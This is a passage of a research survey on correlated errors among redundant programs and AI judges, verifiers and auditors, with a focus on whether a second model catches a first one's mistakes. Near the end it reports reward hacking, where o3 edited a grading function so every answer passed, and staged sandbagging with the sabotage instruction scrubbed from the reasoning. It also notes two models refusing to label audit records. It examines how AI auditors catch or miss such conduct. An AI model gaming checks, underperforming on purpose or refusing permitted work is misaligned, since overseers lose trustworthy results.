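Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. The shared faults turned up in programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain the overlap. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing removes individual slips but leaves common misconceptions, much as the early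 gates do in Han's verifier chains.

Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one.

The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent the method, and several former students argued that the experiment had used casual classroom programming, weak testing and too small a problem. They pointed to their own study, in which six programs in six languages had very few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two programs can fail on the same input through different faults, and a vote fails either way. They also said that the UCLA study had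 not tested whether failures were independent, and that its 64-page specification had fixed many of the algorithms in advance.

A separate experiment led by NASA also found that failures weren't independent, using 20 programs from four universities. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports the results, and one of the critics, John Kelly, co-wrote it. Voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

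Knight and Leveson objected to calculating a system's reliability as if failures were independent, particularly for aircraft, where regulators expect critical failures no more than about once in a billion hours. They did not claim that voting was useless. Butler and Finelli went further on independence, arguing in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming it at such low failure rates.

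### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI agents the 1986 specification. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 screening tests. They then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. Their programs gave the wrong answer when the points formed a long, flat triangle, which can fit inside a much smaller circle. Another group of failures came from an ambiguity in how the specification defines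 angles.

Changing the tool or the language often did not change which inputs a program failed on. Ron and colleagues could compare the failures of 158 pairs of programs from different tools, and in 87 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, which they consider strong evidence for the method. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program failed about 173 times, so voting helped programs of ordinary quality much less. If the programs had failed independently, the average for a group of three would have been below one.

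None of the programs written with OpenAI's Codex that passed the screening failed in the tests. Any one of them would have been at least as good as voting, although nobody could have known that before running the tests. The experiment covers one specification and one attempt per combination, and the specification is old enough that it may have been in the models' training data.

### Shared wrong answers

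Multiple-choice tests make it possible to compare far more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong option. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

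Two models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or were more accurate. Which factor mattered more depended on the leaderboard. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in both models' accuracy was associated with about 13 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2 points for sharing a company. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement, a shared company with 7 and a shared base architecture with 8. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

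A judge that marks work against its own answer will accept a wrong answer if it made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. These false accepts led every judge to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often by more when the models came from the judge's own company. The simulated judges could only compare answers, so a reviewer that examines the reasoning or runs the code has more evidence than they did.

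Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that did assess written answers. First they needed a measure of similarity that wouldn't rate two models as alike just because both are usually right. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

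$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the observed rate of agreement and c_exp is the rate expected from independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. They would choose the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A score of zero means no more agreement than chance, and a score of one means complete agreement.

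CAPA also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, a simple comparison of their top choices would count a disagreement, while CAPA accounts for how close the probabilities are.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured the models' accuracy and similarity to the judges on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

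The preference remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. It was generally weaker for larger judges. These correlations don't establish that similarity causes the higher marks, because the researchers had no way to make a model less similar to a judge while keeping its ability the same. The higher marks could also come from judges rejecting fewer correct answers from similar models, not only from accepting more wrong ones.

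Goel and colleagues separately compared 130 models and found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, the errors that remain in a better generator's work will be harder for an equally good verifier from another company to catch.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what a panel of judges is worth. The panel had nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Its main task was to decide whether a statement follows from a short passage, contradicts it or does neither. An earlier project had collected labels from 100 people for every item, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. Each judge labelled the same 1,000 items, and individual error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

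For each of the 36 possible pairs of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. It is one if two judges err on exactly the same items, and zero if their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts. The average was 0.391. Putting that and the nine judges into the formula for the effective number of votes gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+(9-1)\times0.391}=\frac{9}{4.128}=2.18$$

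The first five judges already provide 1.96 effective votes, and at this correlation the total would stay below 2.6 no matter how many judges were added. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.39 between companies and 0.44 within them, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94.

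A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be accurate, so Kohli also simulated how accurate the same judges would be if they erred independently. The simulation used each judge's actual rates of confusing one label with another, calculated separately for easy, medium and hard items, and drew the nine votes independently 10,000 times per item. On the main task, the predicted accuracy differed from the panel's actual accuracy by 22 percentage points. Kohli repeated the comparison on three other datasets.

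| Task | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statement follow? (main dataset) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Same task, different texts | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Which of two hypotheses fits better? | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Which of two chatbot replies is better? | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

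The panel barely matched its best member on the main dataset and did worse on the others. An organisation would need correct labels to identify the best judge in advance, but a modest labelled sample might help more than adding eight judges.

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items on the main task, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The unanimous labels still had a lower error rate than the best single judge, which was wrong on 28% of all items. But a system that released only unanimous labels and sent the other items to a person would send about two thirds of the work and still release all 29 errors.

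Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement without knowing the correct answers, lowered accuracy on the main dataset from 72.0% to 70.7%. At best, it closed about a tenth of the gap on one of the other datasets. Giving more weight to accurate judges raised accuracy on the main dataset to only 72.2%, even though the weights were set using the correct labels. Weighting judges by how little their errors overlap closed a fifth of the gap on the chatbot replies but made the panel worse on the choice between hypotheses.

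### When every model is wrong

Kohli's effective number of votes is calculated from pairs of judges. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues that pairs can't reveal the more important number, which is how often every model fails at once. An example with three verifiers and 100 faulty changes to the shop's code shows why. Each verifier misses 20 faulty changes, and any two of them both miss 10. Those figures fit both of these cases:

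| Faulty changes missed by | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| All three verifiers | 10 | 0 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly one | 30 | 0 |
| None | 60 | 70 |

The correlation between any two verifiers is 0.375 in both cases. A verifier chain would let through 10 faulty changes in case A and none in case B, while a panel would let through 10 in case A and 30 in case B. The same correlation can therefore make a chain look worse than it is and a panel look better than it is, or the reverse.

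Chen directly measured how often every model fails on the same problem. On 330 competition mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. Voting, or any other method of choosing one of the models' answers, could therefore have been right on at most 94.8% of the problems. The best single model scored 83.6%. On 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed on the same five.

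A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 AI models would fail together on about 2% of the mathematics problems, less than half the observed rate. The prediction was accurate for two models but became steadily worse as Chen added more. This pattern is consistent with a small set of problems that every model gets wrong, similar to the blind spot that limits verifier chains.

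The all-wrong rate measures how often all of Chen's models failed to solve a problem, not how often a verifier would accept a wrong solution. A verifier can reject a wrong solution without being able to find the right one. Models that all fail may also give different wrong answers, and a system that compares their answers would at least detect the disagreement. Because the rate is based on 17 all-wrong problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%, a few faulty answer keys would change it noticeably.

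Chen's results give some support for mixing models of similar accuracy. When three such models voted, they beat three attempts by the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On a harder set of general questions, where the models were not matched for accuracy, majority votes among three models were on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

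### Whether difficulty explains the overlap

Models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard, just as two unrelated students would do worst on the same exam questions. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so a random choice among them is too low a baseline for Kim and colleagues' 60% figure. For more accurate models, a larger share of recorded errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are recorded as making the same mistake.

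*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each pair of models and each question, the researchers measure how often the other models choose the same wrong answer, and count only the pair's agreement beyond that rate. A wrong answer that attracts all the models is therefore no longer taken as a sign of a special link between two of them. The researchers conclude that differences in how two models appear to generate their answers help predict how much their failures overlap.

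Goel and colleagues found that models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main reason for their trend. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 human annotators disagreed. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty of that kind accounts for little of the overlap. Some items may be hard for models but not for people, and neither analysis would account for that.

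The cause of shared mistakes matters less for deciding whether to release work than for choosing a remedy. Knight and Leveson observed that when two programs fail on the same input, the system fails whatever the reason. If models make the same mistakes because they were trained similarly, a differently trained verifier should help. If the problem is hard for every model, the remedy has to be a test suite, more evidence or a more capable checker.

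Another doubt about Kohli's main task is that people often disagree about the correct label. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the most disputed third of the dataset. On 22 of them, no label was chosen by even half the annotators, so calling the models wrong is questionable. But the effective number of votes was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. The judges' errors were also more correlated on the comparison of chatbot replies, which had fixed correct answers, than on the main task.

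Kohli's comparison with people is weaker. It gives a human panel between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. Kohli simulated the panel by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the pool of 100, so it represents ten strangers rather than, for example, ten engineers who trained at the same company. Kohli also treated the pool's majority label as the correct answer, so if most people share a misconception about an item, the method counts them as right and any model that disagrees as wrong. The method therefore can't detect the most serious kind of correlated human error, which Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that people make.

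### Open-ended answers and newer models

Multiple-choice tests can hide shared failures because, with dozens of models and four options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly. In one test of 52 models on 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, Chen found no question that every model got wrong. With the options removed, all the models failed on 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). Five AI judges graded these free-form answers and mostly agreed with each other, but the unanimous errors Kohli reported are a reason not to treat that agreement as proof that the grades were right.

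Open answers also give models more ways to be wrong, so two models that both fail are less likely to fail identically. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied short-answer questions on which a model gives the same wrong answer every time it tries. Asking the model again can't expose such an error. But on the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did this, the larger Llama3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer only 9.6% of the time. A second model would often have given a different answer, showing that at least one of the two was wrong.

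Tan and colleagues then used a second model's internal activity to help detect errors by Qwen2.5-7B. They measured how often the method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, where chance is 50%. Using only Qwen2.5-7B's own activity, the method scored 82.5%. Adding a small second model raised the score to 83.6% if it came from the same family and 84.5% if it came from another. With a large second model, the scores were 86.9% for the same family and 87.9% for another. Using a different family therefore added about one point, while using a much larger second model added more than three.

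These results are consistent if removing the answer options makes it more likely that every model fails, because none can guess, but less likely that they all give the same wrong answer. Comparing the models' complete answers may then be safer than asking one model to approve another's, because a reviewer may accept a plausible mistake that it would not have made itself. For a pull request, this would mean having another agent write the refund feature from scratch, as Ron and colleagues had agents do with the anti-missile program. Many of those agents still made the same geometric mistake.

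The models in most of these studies are now old. Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and most of Kohli's panel dates from the same period. Chen's tests from June 2026 include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but not GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, the pair that Bronsdon uses to check code. More capable models will solve some of the problems that all 67 models failed to solve. That would make shared failures rarer without making the remaining errors any more independent.

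The overlap can also change from one task to another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Eight models followed nearly the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12 with each other. In Kohli's panel, the most similar of the 36 pairs was a Claude model and a Gemini model. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different things. But a team that pairs Claude with Gemini because of a low correlation on one benchmark could find that both miss the same bugs in its code.

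## Experiments on whether a second model finds the first one's errors

The studies of shared mistakes mostly compared models' answers to the same questions, whereas a reviewer judges a finished answer. To test a model as a reviewer, researchers give it work whose errors they already know and count how many it finds.

### Whether a model corrects its own errors

The simplest check is to have a model review its own work. This might fail either because the model doesn't know enough to recognise the error or because it knows enough but still doesn't correct it. Tsui (2025) designed an experiment in *Self-Correction Bench* to distinguish these causes.

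Tsui presented each error in two ways. In one version, the user's message contained a wrong statement, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, Tsui put the same statement into the model's own reply and let the model continue. In the published example, the model pointed out the mistake in the user's message, but when the mistake was in its own reply, it ended the reply without comment. The versions differed only in where the error appeared, so a model that corrects only the user's error has the knowledge to correct its own.

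The material ranged from 286 trivial questions to 1,313 school mathematics problems with a planted reasoning error and 448 harder solutions containing errors that language models had really made. For each model, Tsui calculated

$$\text{gap}=1-\frac{P(\text{correct final answer}\mid\text{error in the model's own reply})}{P(\text{correct final answer}\mid\text{error in the user's message})}$$

Across 14 open models, the gap averaged 64.5%. At that average, a model that recovered from 60 of 100 errors in users' messages would recover from about 21 of the same errors in its own replies. Tsui calls this a self-correction blind spot. It is milder than the blind spots in Han's theory, because the model can catch the error when it appears in a user's message.

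Tsui inserted the errors into the replies, so the 64.5% is not the share of a model's own mistakes that survive self-review. In a separate test, Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as outside text. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they knew enough to catch at least that share. They may be unable to recognise the rest at all, in which case handing the work to a fresh copy of the same model won't help.

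Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after an inserted error reduced the gap on such errors by 89.3%. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many of which included corrections, reduced it by 76.0%. The likely cause of the gap is the training data. In five collections of ordinary chat examples, the typical example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a change of mind. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

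Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a small gap or none. Most leading models now work this way, so the 64.5% figure is a poor guide to their performance. The result on models' natural errors is more troubling for self-review because it suggests that a model often fails to recognise its own mistakes even when they appear to be someone else's.

### A fresh session or a different model

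Tsui suggests that passing one agent's work to another might partly solve the problem, since the second agent receives it as outside text. Song (2026) compared several ways of doing this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each, for a total of 150, including a wrong fact, an internal contradiction and a missing function.

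Song then ran ten kinds of review three times each on all 30 pieces, for 900 sessions. Four kinds used Claude again, either in the session that had written the piece or in a new one. The other six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without the original request. Song scored the reviews by F1, a measure that is high only if a review finds most of the planted errors and raises few false alarms.

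| Review | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, new session | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same session | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude, same session, second pass | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The outside models in the table and Claude in its new session saw only the finished piece. With every model, the average review missed at least 60% of the planted errors. Starting a new session made almost no difference, but asking Claude to review a second time in the same session made the review worse. Only that second review had an F1 significantly different from that of a new Claude session.

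Pairs of reviews found more errors than single reviews. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, each in a new session, together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two new-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

But the mixed pair may have done better simply because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Its one review in that pair found 64 errors, as many as Claude found in two reviews. Song also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, using the 29 pieces on which no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points that is not statistically significant. Switching from Claude to GPT-5.4 for both reviews would have given most of the improvement that came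 from mixing the two models.

The mixed pair's reviews overlapped more than independent reviews would have. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 errors and missed 65, whereas independent reviews with the same individual counts would have found about 96 between them.

The better reviewer also depended on the material. On code, Claude in a new session had the highest F1, 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Claude 24.5%, and all six kinds of outside review beat all four kinds of review by Claude. Song suggests that a model may understand its own programming patterns better than an outsider does, while an outsider brings different expectations to a text. The experiment didn't test that explanation, and Song gives no confidence intervals for the comparisons by type of material.

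Song admits many weaknesses, some of which bear on the main result. The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw model output, because another Claude session copied the reviews into files. In one batch, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song could not confirm that these were real reviews, so he removed the batch. The other batches remain in the analysis, although nobody can check them against the original output.

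The scoring is another problem because a program matched each reviewer's comments to the planted errors, and Song did not check its decisions by hand. The program could credit a comment that only pointed to the right line, and it counted real bugs that Song hadn't planted as false alarms. It also compared words with a Korean answer key, but in the batch used for the main result, 20 of Claude's 30 new-session reviews were in English, while most of the other reviews were in Korean. The program may therefore have missed correct findings by Claude, which would exaggerate the benefit of adding GPT-5.4.

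Claude's results also varied a lot between runs. Its three batches of new-session reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best batch. Depending on which runs Song combined, the mixed pair found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. The mixed pair did better whichever runs were combined, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Since Claude planted the errors, these results don't show how well the reviewers would find mistakes Claude makes by accident.

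### Why better generators are harder to check

The quality of a review also depends on which model made the errors. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, each check answers from all 15. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The verifiers had no answer key and wrote out their reasoning before accepting or rejecting each answer.

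As the generators became more capable, the verifiers caught a smaller share of their errors. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the more capable Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the generators only on problems they had all got wrong at least once, so the drop doesn't come from the stronger generators failing on different problems.

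By Aksu's formula, acceptance by a verifier with a false-accept rate of 32% multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by at most 3.1, even if the verifier never rejects correct work. With a false-accept rate of 83%, the limit is 1.2. It would take a chain of about six independent verifiers with the 83% rate to match one with the 32% rate.

Zhou and colleagues looked at the wrong answers to find out why. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious slips. Strong models tended to make one mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the finished solution looked sound. When the researchers had another model count the obvious slips, it found fewer in the stronger models' solutions.

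Both models in the example are from the Qwen family, and Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves. That similarity might explain part of the drop, but it can't explain all of it, because nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern, including those from other families.

A more capable verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where a model's ability to check rose almost in line with its ability to solve. On hard mathematics problems, verifiers' accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so a mistake in their own solution could lead them to reject a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues found such mistakes in 39.1% of the cases where verifiers rejected correct answers to hard problems.

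GPT-4o was hardly more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B for checking strong generators. Filtering their answers with either model raised the share of correct answers by at most 10 percentage points. Weaker generators gained more from checking. On one set of 181 mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind the larger Gemma2-27B, and filtering both models' answers with GPT-4o cut the gap to 2.5 points.

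A better generator still makes fewer errors, so these results don't justify using a worse one. But a false-accept rate measured on last year's generator may be far too low for this year's. The models in this experiment are old. Zhou and colleagues saw the same trend in reasoning models, but they didn't test the models that companies now use to review code.

### Searching agents' records for cheating

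Organisations also use AI to check how an agent did its work. An agent might pass a test by tampering with it (reward hacking) or deliberately perform below its ability (sandbagging). The finished work may not reveal either, so an AI auditor reads the record of the agent's actions and, where available, its written reasoning.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a dataset called MALT for testing such auditors. It contains 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of these records and found that 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 showed some behaviour that could distort a test result. METR tested the auditors only on the reviewed records.

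The best auditors caught 80% to 90% of the bad records at a setting where they wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Used as a gate, they would have a false-reject rate of 5% and a false-accept rate of 10% to 20%. Access to the agent's reasoning helped a great deal in catching sandbagging but barely helped with reward hacking. An agent that tampers with a test usually leaves evidence in its code, whereas one that deliberately underperforms may leave none outside its reasoning.

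*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, October 2026) repeated the test with newer auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the best ones caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one record, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solves programming problems. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grading program and edited the scoring function so that every answer would pass. Every auditor flagged this. Two models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the records. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have helped, but they kept METR's instructions so that the results would be comparable.

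These detection rates may overstate how often an auditor would catch real misconduct. METR searched its records and found no natural cases of deliberate sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks and had another model remove any mention of the instruction from the reasoning. The edited reasoning can still state plainly that the agent wants to make a mistake, and METR warns that many of these examples are obvious. The dataset has only 103 natural cases of reward hacking, which were found through keyword searches, unusually high scores and automated screening. A case subtle enough to escape all three wouldn't be in the dataset, so the test can't show whether an auditor would catch it.

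### What a 5% false-alarm rate means in practice

Bad behaviour makes up more than half of MALT's reviewed records. It is probably much rarer in everyday use, and METR says its dataset can't be used to estimate how rare. The rarer it is, the larger the share of an auditor's flags that are false alarms. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 records, catches 90% of misconduct, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless records.

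| Records with misconduct | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 100 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 1 | about 500 | 2% |

If 100 of 10,000 records contain misconduct, a person who investigates every flag will read 585 records, 495 of them harmless. That is far less work than reading all 10,000, so the auditor is useful for escalation, as long as somebody has time to read the flagged records and doesn't start to dismiss them out of habit. However, that person won't see the 10 cases of misconduct that the auditor missed.

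Another auditor could recheck the flagged records. If it had the same error rates and erred independently, it would reduce the 495 false alarms to about 25 and keep 81 of the 90 real cases. About three quarters of the remaining flags would then be correct. If both auditors tend to flag the same harmless records, many more false alarms will remain.

A more sensitive auditor would catch more misconduct but raise more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditing isn't yet feasible where catching nearly every case is very important, but that it is extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

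When misconduct is rare, a small mistake about the auditor's false-alarm rate can badly distort even an estimate of the average rate of misconduct. In the 1% example, the auditor flags 5.85% of all records. If its operators know that the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%, they can correct for false alarms and get the true figure of 1%. If they believe the rate is 4%, they get about 2.2%, and if they believe it is 6%, they get a figure below zero. To measure the false-alarm rate on its own records, an organisation needs a sample that people have reviewed carefully.

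### Judgements without an answer key

In the experiments described so far, every item has a right answer. Often there is no answer to look up, for example when a model has to choose between two research plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on this kind of choice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from one to five. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

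The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues used only scores in which the researchers had strong confidence after the discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Models predicted which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, predicted correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with the original preferences 77% of the time.

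The human figure is approximate. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues randomly picked one score from the two researchers who had not taken part in the discussion behind the label. The proposal with the higher score counted as the human choice, even if the two scores came from different people. Agreement was 83% when the same researcher had scored both proposals, but this was true of only 50 of the 92 pairs. Both figures describe the clearest cases. Before the discussions and the filtering, agreement was only 53%, so experts would probably do much worse on proposals picked at random.

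With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing, and their ranking means little. Fable 5 scored higher (69%) on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

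Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both are among the leading models on general tests of agents. According to the jury theorem, voting can't improve accuracy when each judge is right only half the time.

A low score on TASTE shows that a model disagrees with experienced researchers, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong, because nobody has carried out the proposed research to see which plans work. The result still matters for anyone who wants to replace expert reviewers, since the models can't yet reproduce the experts' judgement even when the experts felt sure.

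Models do much better when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them design experiments one at a time, using the results of each to plan the next. A separate agent wrote all the code, so the test didn't reward programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5's experiments needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert's to reach the same result, although the confidence interval for its advantage is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times).

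The two benchmarks measure different skills. Sherburn tested how well models run a series of experiments, while Baig and colleagues tested whether they can choose between plans on paper. But the contrast suggests that AI judgement is weakest when models must decide without seeing results, such as when a verifier judges whether a product design is sensible or a research question is worth asking.

### Which changes to a review help

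Using a fresh session alone has the weakest support. In Song's experiment, it raised F1 by a statistically insignificant 1.5 percentage points over review in the original session and hardly changed which errors Claude found. New-session and same-session reviews shared 59.9% of the errors that either had found. Two new-session reviews shared 52.2%, so changing the session made the reviews differ no more than repeating them did. A fresh session may still help models that have the gap Tsui measured.

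Changing the model changed the findings. Claude's new-session reviews shared 46.1% of their findings with GPT-5.4 and 36.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Low overlap alone doesn't make a good reviewer. Flash found fewer errors than Claude, which by itself lowers the overlap, and outside models can also add their own mistakes. About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge, and most of those were claims that a real feature or tool didn't exist. Zhou and colleagues mention a separate study by Lu and colleagues that found checking across model families particularly effective. Song's results suggest giving an outside reviewer's capability priority over differences in training.

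A tool can add evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) used a program to check each equation as a model wrote it while solving mathematics problems. The program calculates both sides of the equation with sample numbers. If they differ, it deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty line and adds a short note with the two values. The model then has to find the correction itself.

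On 2,700 problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B from 62.4% to 68.0%, Gemma-4-12B from 45.2% to 48.2% and Qwen3-4B from 23.4% to 24.8%. The models wrote 6% to 7% more text. Accuracy rose by 6.0 to 10.2 points on answers where the program found an error, and stayed about the same on the others. The program's note begins with "Wait", the same word that helped Tsui's models, so some of the gain may come from the prompt to reconsider rather than the calculation.

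The equation check doesn't catch a misread question, a poor strategy or a correct calculation that starts from a false assumption. Zhou and colleagues found that strong generators are prone to such errors, in which every later step follows consistently from an early mistake. Equation checks might therefore become less useful as generators improve. But in this test, the most accurate of the three models gained the most, because the program found something to correct in more than half of its answers.

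A model can find some of those deeper errors by examining the consequences of the work. In *Opt-Verifier*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models turn written problems into equations for a solver, a program that finds the best solution. One problem is how to send as much water as possible through a network of reservoirs. If the model leaves out the requirement that the water entering each intermediate reservoir equals the water leaving it, the solver still returns an answer without an error message.

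Opt-Verifier has one agent explain the solver's answer in plain language and another look for anything impossible, such as a reservoir that releases more water than it receives. Other agents translate the equations back into a description of the problem and compare it with the original. Across five benchmarks, the system solved 64.3% of problems, compared with 50.6% for the best earlier system that also relied on prompting. The checks don't account for all of that gain, because the system also works out the standard structure of each problem before it writes any equations.

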